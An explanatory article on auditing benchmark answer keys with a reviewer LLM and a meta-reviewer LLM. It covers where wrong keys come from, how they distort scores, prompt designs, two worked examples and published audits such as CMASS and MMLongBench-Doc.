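# Using a reviewer and a meta-reviewer LLM to find and confirm errors in benchmark answer keys

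## Benchmark answer keys and why they contain errors

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score AI models. Its answer key stores an answer to each question, and a program reports the share of a model's answers that agree with the key. Some stored answers are wrong, too narrow or out of date, so a model can lose a point for a correct answer. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can check the key for such errors. One model, the reviewer, looks for faulty answers and proposes corrections. A separate model call, the meta-reviewer, then accepts or rejects each proposal before anyone changes the key.

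Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, trace the word "benchmark" to land surveying, where a groove in a surface supported a levelling rod and gave surveyors a fixed point for measuring heights. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) compares an AI benchmark to a standardized test. Benchmark results can have large consequences. On a 1987 speech benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, the AI systems of the day did no better than plain statistical methods, and the result contributed to a steep fall in funding. In 2012 a neural network's win on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, started the boom in deep learning. Eriksson and colleagues also note that the EU's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

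### How a program marks an answer

Marking is simplest when the key holds a deterministic answer, meaning one that a fixed rule can mark right or wrong, such as an option letter, a number, a name or a list. A fixed rule can't mark how persuasive an essay is. In multiple-choice marking, the grader (the program that does the marking) compares the letter the model chose with the letter in the key. Exact-match marking compares a word or phrase with the key character by character.

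*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), an experiment in which one model reviews another's solutions, grades numerical answers without human or model judgment. Its grader takes the value from a line that begins with the word ANSWER, or the last number in the response if there is no such line. It then evaluates fractions such as 31/5, strips typesetting code, and accepts the answer only if it exactly equals the key.

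In one question from SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems, someone has 14 bags with equal numbers of cookies, and there are 28 cookies and 86 candies altogether. The question is how many bags of cookies there are. The correct answer is 14, but the answer key has 2, so a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. The 2 is presumably 28 divided by 14, the number of cookies in each bag, so a model that just divides the first two suitable numbers is marked correct. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025) lists this among the wrong answers found in well-known benchmarks.

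The rule can also fail where the key is right. On *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, exact matching marked models wrong for writing "the entire limb" where the key had "entire_limb". In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) show a model giving the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) where the key had (√6/18)P. The two are equal, as multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 shows, yet the benchmark's own grader gave the answer zero. Whether to blame the key or the grader is partly a matter of taste. A longer list of accepted wordings would fix the first case, while the second needs a grader that can recognize equivalent algebraic expressions.

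### Where wrong keys come from

Haste is the most common cause. Many benchmarks rely on crowd workers or on material that users posted to websites, and Eriksson and colleagues point out that such annotation can be noisy and lack specialist knowledge. The reading test SQuAD2.0 needed questions that its passages could not answer, and one worker wrote one by changing "is" to "isn't". Vendrow and colleagues reprint the result: "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" Experts also rushed their work on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question, and no full accuracy check was required.

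Other errors come from copying. Builders often assemble a new benchmark from older ones and copy their mistakes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) found that faulty answers from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, reappear in later benchmarks, sometimes across many generated variants of one question. By then, people treat the original answer as settled. Copying also introduces new errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2025) describes answers that were B in the source and became C in the benchmark. A Stanford AI Lab post on its paper *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that text-recognition software confused the Thai numerals for seven and three in an exam from Thailand.

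Some answer keys are generated automatically. Land and Bikel inspected suspicious items by hand in benchmarks that ask which of several responses is best, and the most common fault they found was a mechanical labelling rule. For example, one builder's template labels a terse response correct and pairs it with a detailed response in which a program has inserted an error. If the error is slight and the terse response says very little, the "wrong" response may be better. In another case, an automatic judge had preferred a response on Japanese business etiquette that wrongly stated that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

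The last source of errors is filtering for difficulty, which is less obvious because it looks like quality control. When models score too well on a benchmark, builders make a harder one by keeping the questions that models fail. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) accepted a mathematics question only if at most three of five models solved it, and *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) rejected questions that models answered correctly. But a correct answer is also marked as a failure when the key is wrong, so this kind of filter keeps questions with wrong keys along with hard ones.

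In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured how often the label is wrong when every model fails on a photograph. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, each labelled with what it shows. People have since relabelled the whole set from scratch, and by their labels 11.1% of the original ones are wrong. Guo ran 66 image classifiers over the set and kept only the 1,892 photographs that all of them got wrong according to the original labels. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. The filter kept roughly one in five of the mislabelled photographs and fewer than one in fifty of the correctly labelled ones. A builder of hard tests wants correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no model names anything that is there, and only 11% of the kept photographs fit that description.

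This effect is not inevitable. Guo's audit found no more wrong labels in ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a classifier had misclassified, than in ImageNet itself, possibly because annotators selected clear single-object pictures after the filtering. Guo's measurements also concern images, not text. *From Small to Large* (2026) offers weaker evidence of the same effect in text, reporting that twelve models all missed the same 107 medical questions. In the three questions the paper reproduces, the models agree with one another and disagree with the key. One asks for the next step in an emergency, and every model chose to assess the patient and summon help, while the key says to check the pulse. No clinician judged these questions, so the errors in the key are only suspected. In Ansari and colleagues' study, physicists examined 152 cases from three benchmarks drawn from public sources in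 which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model. They found the model at fault in four.

### What a few wrong keys do to scores

If 5 keys in 100 are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95. Errors at this rate mattered little when good models scored 60, but they matter a great deal near the top, where the leading models may be only two or three points apart. In early 2025 the best models had levelled off at about 95% on GSM8K, and Vendrow and colleagues found about 5% of that benchmark to be flawed, counting both broken questions and wrong answers. On several of the fifteen benchmarks they examined, the share of flawed items was larger than the leading models' error rate, so the models must have matched the key on some flawed items.

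Wrong keys can also put models in the wrong order. For example, two models might answer the same 100 items, five of which have wrong keys. The first model answers 99 correctly and misses one item whose key is correct, so it scores 94. The second answers 97 correctly. One of its three mistakes is on an item whose key is correct, but the other two match wrong keys and are marked correct, so it scores 96. A reader choosing by score would pick the worse model.

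Models reproduce errors in answer keys, some more often than others. Land and Bikel found one reward model (a model that rates other models' responses) that agreed with 78% of the keys they had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for comparable models. They could not tell whether it had been trained on the benchmark data or whether its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

The effect of correcting benchmark errors on model rankings varies a lot. Guo rescored models on the part of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet. Although 32% of those images had no correct label among the accepted answers, the best model's accuracy changed by only about one point, and models in the top ten moved by at most two places. On GSM8K, Stanford AI Lab found that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second after revision. This is likely because many of the GSM8K faults were in how answer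 formats were graded, such as rejecting "$4.00" when the expected answer was "4". Such a fault can lower the score of just one model because of how it writes numbers, while an error that affects all models equally lowers every score and leaves the order mostly intact.

Errors in a benchmark can make scores very inaccurate. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 61.0% on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory. Physicists in Ansari and colleagues' study repaired 29 of the problems or their reference solutions and dropped one. Under the same grading procedure, the model's score rose to 87.2%.

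Some of the remaining failures are real, so blaming them all on bad keys would be the opposite mistake. Vendrow and colleagues found that models still made errors after their fifteen benchmarks were cleaned, even though researchers had been retiring such benchmarks as solved. For example, most of the models they tested in January 2025 could not work out whether "it" meant the pen or the coffee in a sentence about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it got full of ink".

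### Earlier ways of finding the errors

A search for wrong keys can flag correct keys or miss wrong ones, and precision and recall measure these two kinds of mistake. Suppose that 8 of 100 keys are wrong, and a reviewer flags 5 keys as wrong, 4 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flags that are real errors, here 4 out of 5, or 80%. Recall is the share of all real errors that the reviewer flagged, here 4 out of 8, or 50%. Flagging all 100 items would raise recall to 100% but lower precision to 8%. Precision is much easier to measure because it only requires checking the 5 flagged items. Measuring recall also requires checking the other 95 to find the 4 errors that the reviewer missed.

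The oldest way to find errors is to have people annotate everything again. In the work by Gema and colleagues, fourteen experts did this for 5,700 questions from MMLU, a test of 57 subjects. The process is slow, and people disagree. People have independently relabelled ImageNet's validation set twice, and Guo found that the two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images.

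A bug bounty rewards members of the public for finding errors. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety offered rewards for serious errors in Humanity's Last Exam until 21 March 2025. They then removed the errors that participants had correctly reported and, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page, finalized the set at 2,500 questions that April. Participants choose which items to check, so an item with no reported error may be correct or may never have been checked.

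Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a program to flag possible label errors in ten widely used image, text and audio datasets, and crowd workers to check them. For each dataset, they obtained a classifier's predictions on items it had not trained on. Their technique, confident learning, uses those predictions to estimate how often items of one class carry the label of another, and from that how many errors the dataset contains. It then ranks the items by how far the classifier's probability for the stored label falls below its probability for the most likely alternative, and flags those with the largest gaps, up to the estimated number of errors. Five crowd workers reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed a sample. An item counted as an error if fewer than three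 workers agreed with its stored label.

On average, 51% of the automatic flags were real errors, ranging from 15 of 100 on handwritten digits to 275 of 307 on sound clips. Errors made up at least 3.3% of items on average, and at least about 6% on ImageNet. These figures are minimums because nobody checked the unflagged items, so the study did not measure recall. In the relabelling that Guo used, 11.1% of ImageNet items were errors. The two studies define errors differently, but the gap suggests that the 2021 search missed roughly half of ImageNet's errors.

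Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels did not change how models ranked on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, a smaller image set. They also found that larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones. They estimated that a rise of only 6% in the share of mislabelled ImageNet items would be enough for a small network, ResNet-18, to outperform the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

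### Language models as checkers

Confident learning suits benchmarks with a fixed list of classes, but a physics problem has no such list, and checking its answer key means solving it. Stanford AI Lab notes that MMLU alone has more than 14,000 questions, that each needs a reviewer who knows the subject, and that finding grading errors also requires reading the models' responses. Most benchmarks therefore go unrevised after release.

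Vendrow and colleagues gave every question to several language models and inspected by hand only the items where at least one model's answer differed from the key. Their method misses a faulty item whenever all the models agree with its key. Stanford AI Lab relied more on the model, giving it the question, the key and a few sample responses, and asking whether the item was valid and, if not, what was wrong with it. Human experts then reviewed the verdicts. A language model can attempt the problem, explain its objection and recognise "the entire limb" as the answer in the key, for less money per item than any panel of experts.

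The reviewer LLM can also object to a correct key, so a second model checks its objections. This second model is called a meta-reviewer, a term from conference peer review. ACL Rolling Review is a reviewing service for computational linguistics, and its guide, *Peer review process participants*, says that at least three reviewers read each submission. An area chair, also called a meta-reviewer, oversees them and summarizes their conclusions with a recommendation. *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (2024) lists the meta-reviewer's duties as including detecting low-quality reviews and, often, reading the manuscript itself. These duties carry over to answer keys, where the meta-reviewer has only one review and must decide whether its objection holds.

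## How the reviewer and the meta-reviewer work, step by step

People who audit benchmarks use different names for the two parts of a two-stage review. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) describes the repair of BIRD, a benchmark of questions that models answer by writing database queries. In that repair, an "LLM reviewer" flags errors and suggests corrections, but two human experts, rather than a second LLM, confirm them. Other audits pair an "auditor" or a "hunter" with a "verifier". The procedure starts with choosing which items to review and ends with applying a fixed rule to decide whether the answer key changes.

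### Choosing the items

The simplest choice is to review every item. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) did this for all 1,047 test items of MedCalc-Bench, in which a model reads patient notes and calculates a medical score, such as one for bleeding risk. A full review can be cheap. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 50 complex bioinformatics tasks with five models for under $15. But the cost rises with the number of items, and web searches and repeated runs add to the cost of each review.

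Many audits therefore start with the items on which models disagree with the key. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, a multiple-choice question advances to the next stage when at least half of the models choose the same option and the key has a different one. Models that are guessing tend to choose different options, so agreement suggests that the models have a reason for their choice, though the reason may be a common misconception.

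Zhang (2026), in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, corrected a benchmark of 1,082 questions about long PDF documents, starting with those that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on. Wrong keys are concentrated among such questions. Zhang points out that this kind of search can't give the error rate of the whole benchmark. Reviewing a random sample of the remaining questions would help estimate that rate, and could also catch wrong keys that the models agree with.

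*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a Google benchmark of questions that people find easy, used Claude Fable 5.2, a model from Anthropic, to review failed answers after marking. Claude read one failed answer for each of 1,492 failing pairs of question and model, alongside the reference answer. It labelled about 3% of the wrong answers as possibly correct or at least defensible. A Google model then repeated the labelling to check the percentages. It labelled everything afresh instead of ruling on Claude's flags, so this was not a two-stage review.

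### What the reviewer sees and returns

The reviewer needs the question, the key and the marking rule. Without the rule, it can't tell whether the answer "the entire limb" would be marked correct when the key is "entire_limb". In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), a model first gathers a benchmark's files and records where to find each task's reference answer and marking script. The auditing model must open and read those files before it makes any claim about them.

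The reviewer may also see models' answers. Wang and colleagues run their audit either on the task definition alone or with recordings of model runs and how they were marked, and they found more faults when they included the recordings. Tu and colleagues give a possible reason, which is that a tolerance that is too strict may become apparent only when the marking script rejects a correct answer. However, a reviewer that sees four of five models give the same answer may take the agreement as proof that the answer is correct, so the prompt should present these answers as claims to test.

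Search and code tools let the reviewer check things it couldn't check from memory alone. In the MedCalc-Bench audit, it could look up the official rule for each medical score. It also received the formula the benchmark's builders had applied and the measurements they had extracted from the patient's notes, so it could trace a wrong score to a faulty formula or a misread measurement.

In outline, a reviewer's prompt might contain these instructions:

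1. Solve the question from its text alone. Write down the answer with its calculation or source, and note any other reading that a careful person could defend.
2. Read the key and the marking rule. Work out whether the rule would accept the answer from step 1.
3. If it would not, suspect a slip of your own first. Reread every condition in the question, redo the arithmetic in code, and check the date of each source.
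4. Raise a flag only with evidence that the key is wrong or incomplete. A hard question is not a faulty one.
5. Return a verdict (key correct, key wrong, key incomplete, or unsure), a proposed key in the format that the grader expects, the type of error, and the evidence.

A model can't disregard an answer key in its context, so step 1 needs a separate message without the key.

Published prompts have similar requirements. Wang and colleagues' prompt requires each finding to include a category, a severity from 0 to 2, a claim with the reason it matters, the files that support it and a suggested fix. The model must return an empty list if the evidence does not support a fault. This instruction is important because a model told only to find errors may invent some. Ye and colleagues likewise told their auditing model to flag a score only when it could state a clinically meaningful inconsistency.

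Tu and colleagues have the model work through six phases, from understanding the task to merging duplicate findings. If a single fix would settle two findings, the model must report them as one, which in a two-stage review would save the meta-reviewer from judging the same fault twice. The model also estimates the probability that each fault is real, and the program drops findings rated below 0.3. Tu and colleagues caution that these estimates are not calibrated, so findings rated at 0.8 need not be right 80% of the time. A cut-off can therefore remove the weakest findings, but it can't replace a second check.

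The verdict also needs an option for uncertain cases. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) have a model check translations of English sentences into first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "every dog barks". The model answers "yes", "no" or "?" and proposes a better formula where needed. With only "yes" and "no", it would have to treat one reading of an ambiguous sentence as correct, or reject a formula that captures another legitimate reading. The "?" also lets the model abstain when it cannot determine whether a translation is correct.

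### What the meta-reviewer sees and returns

The meta-reviewer runs as a new call, with none of the reviewer's conversation in front of it. It gets the question, the marking rule and the same tools, and its instructions might be these:

1. Solve the question from its text alone.
2. Compare the result with two candidate answers, labelled A and B in random order so that nothing shows which one is the current key. Make the best case for each.
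3. Read the evidence for the proposed change. Open each source, find the passage, and check that it concerns the same thing, date and unit as the question. Run every calculation again.
4. Return a ruling, with the passage or calculation that settled it.

The meta-reviewer has to judge both the objection and the replacement, because a reviewer can correctly object to a key and then propose another wrong answer. The verifier in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* can accordingly find the key wrong, the key right, both answers wrong, or the matter uncertain. The same outcomes suit a general meta-reviewer:

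| Ruling | What the meta-reviewer has found | What happens to the item |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | The key is wrong and the proposed key is right | A script installs the proposed key |
| Reject | The key is right | The key stays |
| Uncertain | The evidence does not settle the matter | The key stays, and a person may look at it |
| Both wrong | Neither answer is right | The item leaves the scored set until someone repairs it |

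When the key is a list, the meta-reviewer should rule on each entry separately, since only one may be doubtful. In *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025), people revising a set of search questions pooled the key's answers with the models' and labeled each one as match, no match or debatable. They removed the debatable answers from both the key and the models' responses before scoring, so those answers neither earned nor lost points.

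### From a ruling to a changed key

A key changes only when the reviewer has flagged it, the meta-reviewer has confirmed the flag, and the proposed key has passed a few mechanical tests. One useful test is to submit the proposed key to the grader as if it were a model's answer and check that it gets full marks. Zhang found six questions in MMLongBench-Doc on which no answer could earn points, because the stored answer did not fit its declared format. For example, a program that expects a whole number can't read "21%". Some confirmed errors require rewording or deleting the question instead of changing the key.

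A change log then lets other people dispute each decision. Zhang changed 106 of the 1,082 entries and published each change with the original entry, the correction, and a note that quotes the page or shows the arithmetic. The release also includes the original file for comparison. For example, the key gave 60.3% as the percentage change in Amazon's allowance for returned goods from 2016 to 2017, but the allowance fell from 156 to 62, so the correct answer is (62 − 156) / 156, or −60.3%. Thirteen entries from the first round of work lack such reasoning, and Zhang acknowledges this in the notes instead of supplying a justification afterwards.

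The log should also include rejected flags, or the next reviewer will raise the same objections and someone will have to settle them again. The corrected key needs a version number, because scores under the old and new keys are not comparable.

### Two invented items

Suppose a benchmark includes the question "How many days did February 1900 have in the Gregorian calendar?" The answer key is 29, and the grader accepts only that number.

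The reviewer first solves the question without the key. In the Gregorian calendar, a year divisible by 4 is a leap year, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. 1900 is not divisible by 400, so February 1900 had 28 days. The reviewer then reads the key, finds that the grader would reject 28, and checks its own answer with a calendar program, which also gives 28. It returns the verdict "key wrong", a proposed key of 28, the error type "wrong calculation", and the leap-year rule and program output as evidence.

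The meta-reviewer also arrives at 28. It then has to make the best case for each candidate answer. The case for 29 is reasonable because Russia still used the Julian calendar in 1900, and in that calendar every fourth year is a leap year without exception. But the question names the Gregorian calendar, which rules this reading out. The meta-reviewer runs the program again and confirms the flag, and a script changes the key to 28. If the question had not named a calendar, it might have been better to add one than to change the key.

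A second item describes a game show. A car is behind one of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks a door. The host, who does not know where the car is, opens one of the other two doors at random and reveals a goat. What is the probability that the contestant wins the car by switching to the remaining door? The key is 1/2.

This time the reviewer mistakenly flags the key as wrong. It takes the question for the Monty Hall problem, a famous puzzle whose answer is 2/3, and cites an encyclopedia article as evidence. The article is accurate, but it describes the famous version, in which the host knows where the car is and always opens a door with a goat. Real models make this kind of mistake. In *Humanity's First Exam*, about 8% of wrong answers came from missing a changed detail and either solving the familiar version of a puzzle or accepting a false premise.

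The meta-reviewer counts cases. The car can be in three places, and the host can open either of two doors, which gives six equally likely combinations. In two of them the host reveals the car, and the question excludes those. In the remaining four, the car is behind the contestant's door twice and behind the other closed door twice, so the probability is 1/2. The meta-reviewer then opens the cited article, finds that the host in the article knows where the car is, and rejects the flag, so the key stays at 1/2.

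If the meta-reviewer had also recognized the famous puzzle and stopped there instead of counting, the two models would have agreed on 2/3 and replaced a correct key with a wrong one.

### Reasons for the design

Solving the question before reading the key guards against anchoring, the tendency to drift towards an answer one has already seen. For this reason, Ye and colleagues hid the stored score from a second model agent that recomputed every medical score. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, a human expert likewise investigates each item before opening the model's error report, and so can find errors that the model missed.

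Brunello and colleagues built two versions of their check. In one, the model judges the stored formula directly. In the other, it ignores the stored formula and judges a new one that it writes itself. A stored answer is a helpful starting point if it is usually right, but it can mislead the model if it is often wrong. Starting afresh can make the task harder, because some answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, factoring 8,633 takes some work, but one multiplication confirms that its factors are 89 and 97. A reviewer should therefore solve the question first and then check the key on its merits, without treating every disagreement as an error in the key.

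It is harder to decide whether the meta-reviewer should read the reviewer's argument. A fluent argument with a genuine source could persuade the meta-reviewer even if it's wrong, as it might have in the game-show item. But if the meta-reviewer sees none of the reviewer's work, it only solves the question a second time and can't use a rare document that the reviewer found. A sensible compromise is to let it solve the question alone, then show it the reviewer's sources and calculations, but not the reviewer's commentary or stated confidence.

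Two copies of one model are likely to make the same errors, and using models from different companies is meant to reduce this overlap. Ye and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for both the audit and the recomputation to keep the labels consistent, and relied on physicians to catch its errors. Experiments are needed to measure how much independence a different model family or a separate context adds. The meta-reviewer's capability also matters, because a weak model may reject corrections it can't follow.

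Zhang's work shows why a second reading is not always enough and a calculation may be necessary. Many questions in MMLongBench-Doc have the key "Not answerable", and Zhang also counted "none" or 0 as correct if the document contains the place the question asks about and verifiably lacks the thing it asks for. A question about bicycles in a photograph of a street with three cars, a truck and no bicycles passes this test. A question about page 200 of a shorter document fails because the page is missing. Zhang applied the test to all 208 questions with this key and widened 14 keys.

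A question about a slide deck asked for "another two companies" with a phone number, and its answer key was a candidate for widening. Through two rounds of review, the answer appeared to be "none". A mechanical check then found one such company, so "none" would have been wrong. Zhang recommends running an executable check before widening any key, because no later step will reveal that the key accepts wrong answers.

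Repeated votes reduce random mistakes by the model. Ye and colleagues ran each of their two model stages five times on every item and required at least four runs to agree. If fewer than four recomputations gave the same score, they deferred the item and assigned no new label. Suppose a single run wrongly flags a certain correct key 20% of the time. If the runs were independent, at least four of the five would flag it only about 0.7% of the time. But the vote also loses some real errors. An error that a single run catches 80% of the time would get at least four votes only about 74% of the time. Runs of the same model are also not independent. If the model mistakes the game-show question for the famous puzzle every time, all five votes will be wrong.

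When doubt remains, the existing key stays. In most benchmarks, correct keys far outnumber wrong ones, so an unproven objection is more likely to be mistaken than its author thinks. Changing a key also breaks comparisons with published scores, so it is worth doing only for a real error. A capable system disagreed with roughly 95 keys that Zhang could not prove wrong, so Zhang left them unchanged. Some of these are probably errors, and the benchmark will keep marking correct answers to those questions wrong. But readers can see that these keys are disputed because Zhang recorded them, whereas a key that was wrongly changed would look settled.

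### Hunters and verifiers in CMASS

*CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related design. It ties questions from four existing benchmarks to one fixed collection of 553 million web documents, so that researchers can compare search systems on the same material. The first version, from August 2026, used independent model checks and human review. The version of 25 October added "hunters" to challenge answers that had passed an earlier check.

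An auditor model first breaks each question into its conditions and looks for documents that support each one. It returns "pass", "pass with fixes" if only the supporting evidence needs adjusting, or "fail". A hunter then checks the answers that passed by searching for rival answers, missing or wrongly included list members, conflicting figures, and other readings of the question. If the answer is a count or another calculation over several things, or if someone has changed it, two hunters search in different ways, using documents that list the members and searches for particular candidates by name.

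A separate verifier reads the passages that a hunter cites, in context, and decides whether each finding invalidates the question or its answer. If one does, the question gets one more repair attempt, and if a second such finding is verified, the question is excluded. One of the paper's authors then reviews each remaining question and decides whether to accept it. For three of the four source benchmarks, where the permitted revisions could remove conditions or change answers, a fresh model agent checks the question once more after the author's review.

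The verifier does much the same job as the meta-reviewer, and it sees the evidence for each objection. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues hid the first verdict from the second judge in a different task, deciding which documents support an answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged 23,096 question-document pairs again without seeing the first judge's decision and disagreed with it on 2,043 (8.8%). A further call settled the disagreements. Hiding the verdict is easy in that task because both judges can read the same full document, but a hunter's finding may rest on a document that the verifier would never come across on its own.

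The reviewer makes the first pass over the answer keys, so any error it misses never reaches the meta-reviewer. Adding a hunter, which examines answers that another model has already approved, should raise recall by catching some of these errors. It would also require more searches and produce more false objections for the meta-reviewer to reject.

*CMASS* also has a rule, which any reviewer with a search tool could use, that failing to find evidence proves nothing. One question asked for the months from 2020 to 2023 that met a condition on US petrol prices, and the stored answer included August and September 2023. The table that the search retrieved ended in April 2023, which left those two months unverified but didn't make them wrong. The team therefore narrowed the question to 2020–2022, where it could check every month. In another case, the evidence did show an error. A question asked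 how many US states met two geographical conditions, and the stored answer was 8. That count wrongly included Kentucky, whose lowest point is in a different county from the one named in the question, so the team corrected the answer to 7.

Unlike a review that defaults to the existing key, *CMASS* excludes a question from the collection if a plausible rival answer remains unresolved. This suits a team building a new benchmark, which can drop a question with little harm. A team correcting a benchmark already in use has published scores to preserve, so it has more reason to leave a doubtful key alone and list it as disputed.

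The team saves the original and revised versions of each question, the reason for every edit, the quotations, the search history and each verdict. A script checks that every quotation occurs in the document cited for it. The team also records the stage at which it excluded a question and the reason. Of the 423 questions in the October version, 243 are unchanged and 23 have a different answer. These numbers do not measure how many of the original keys were wrong, since the team made some changes only to fit the questions to its documents. The hunters also cannot prove that an accepted answer is the only correct one without reading all 553 million documents, and Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues describe acceptance after an unsuccessful search as a best-effort judgment.

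## The kinds of error the review finds, and the repair each needs

A confirmed flag means an item is faulty, but the right repair depends on the fault. A new key fixes an item whose stored answer is wrong. But if the question can be read two ways, a new key only changes which reading is unfairly marked wrong. The table groups faults by repair, in broader categories than the audits by Gema and colleagues and by Tu and colleagues use.

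| Fault | What proves it | Repair | Can researchers rescore saved responses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | A calculation or source that rules out the stored answer and supports another | Replace the key | Yes |
| Over-restrictive answer set | One correct answer that the key lacks | Add the missing answers | Yes |
| Stale fact | Dated sources for the old and new answers | Update the key, or put a date in the question | Only with an updated key, and only responses from after the fact changed |
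| Ambiguous or unanswerable question | Two defensible readings with different answers, or missing information | Reword or remove the question | Not if the wording changes |
| Faulty marking rule | A correct response that the grader rejects | Change the rule | Yes |

The distinction in the last column comes from *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026), an audit of nine benchmarks in which models apply written rules to particular cases. Researchers can regrade saved responses if the question stays the same, but the models have to answer again if it changes. Removing a question leaves the other responses usable, but the new score covers fewer questions, so it should be reported with the number of questions before and after the removal.

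The main problem often lies outside the stored answer. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* describes a check of the first 100 GSM8K questions as marked by HELM, a suite that runs many benchmarks. About 30 were invalid. Going by the paper's percentages, about 28 of these had marking faults, one had a wrong key and one was ambiguous.

Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026), in *ELT-Bench-Verified*, found a similar pattern in ELT-Bench, which asks AI agents to gather data from several sources and turn it into specified tables. A program grades each column by comparing it with a stored reference column. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 660 columns that did not match. Claude Opus 4.5 investigated the mismatches, and a data engineer checked all its findings. The agent caused 442 of the mismatches and the benchmark caused 218. Of those 218, the grader had rejected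 an equivalent answer in 156, the column's description was ambiguous in 32, and the reference values were wrong in 30. A reviewer that reads only questions and keys would miss most of these benchmark faults.

### Is the key correct, and is it the only correct answer?

A multiple-choice question may have B as its key when D is also correct. A reviewer that only checks whether the key is correct will approve the question, and a model that chooses D will lose the point.

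Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to audit draft questions for *KLEAR*, a set of 287 Korean multiple-choice questions. The model solved each draft question and then judged it on eleven separate criteria, including whether the stored answer is correct, whether exactly one option is correct, and whether the question has a single reading and supplies everything needed to answer it. A ruling of "uncertain" counted as a failure. Of 1,964 drafts, 1.2% failed on correctness, 1.9% on having one correct option and 1.1% on having a single reading. GPT-5.5 had also written the drafts, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes.

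With a separate ruling for each kind of error, the builder knows which repair to make. A wrong key needs replacing. If two options are correct, the builder can rewrite one of them or accept both. Kim and colleagues classified 5,808 wrong responses to older Korean benchmarks, but they grouped wrong keys, ambiguous or duplicate options and typos under "defective question". They attributed 342 of the responses mainly to that category, which doesn't show how many of the questions need a new key.

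### A plainly wrong key

A key is plainly wrong when the question has a definite answer and the key gives a different one. In RuleArena Tax, one of the benchmarks that Xiao and Cai audited, a form tells the taxpayer to subtract one line from another and to enter 0 if the result is negative. In one case the result is 7,102 − 8,192 = −1,090. The program that generated the key kept the negative number, so the key is a refund of $387, although the taxpayer owes $703.

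The instruction and one subtraction are enough to prove the fault. Xiao and Cai corrected only this step and recomputed all 300 keys, of which 27 changed. They then re-marked saved responses from three models. Each model gained between 15 and 25 correct answers, and Claude Haiku 5.5's lead over Gemma 4 31B shrank from 14 answers to 4. One Haiku response lost its point because its mistakes had happened to cancel out and produce the old key.

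Running a faulty program again gives the same wrong answer. OpenExempt, also in the audit, covers US bankruptcy law, which lets debtors protect some property from creditors, up to set amounts called exemptions. One question asks for the most that each exemption can protect. A married couple owns a car worth $48,900. Arizona exempts $15,000 for a vehicle, and spouses may combine their exemptions, so the maximum is $30,000. The key is $15,000 because the program applies each exemption only once.

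Xiao and Cai reran the program on 300 test records and reproduced every published answer, including the wrong ones. The rerun could not reveal errors in the code because it used the same code that had generated the answers. In the hardest set of questions, claiming the exemption again would have protected more money for 84 of the 124 pairs of asset and exemption they tested. They found the fault by comparing this program with the program for a later task, which can claim an exemption twice. A reviewer also needs to work out the answer in a different way, such as by hand or with newly written code. The car question also omits that the owners are married, so a full repair would have to add that. Language models helped with the readings in this audit and no legal experts took part, so its arithmetic findings are firmer than its legal ones.

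A program can also reach the right answer by mistake. In a tax case from DeonticBench, Alice should receive a $2,000 exemption for herself and another for her father. The reference program counts the father twice and leaves Alice out, so the total is still $4,000. The answer key needs no repair, but anyone who reuses the program as a worked solution or as training data will copy the errors.

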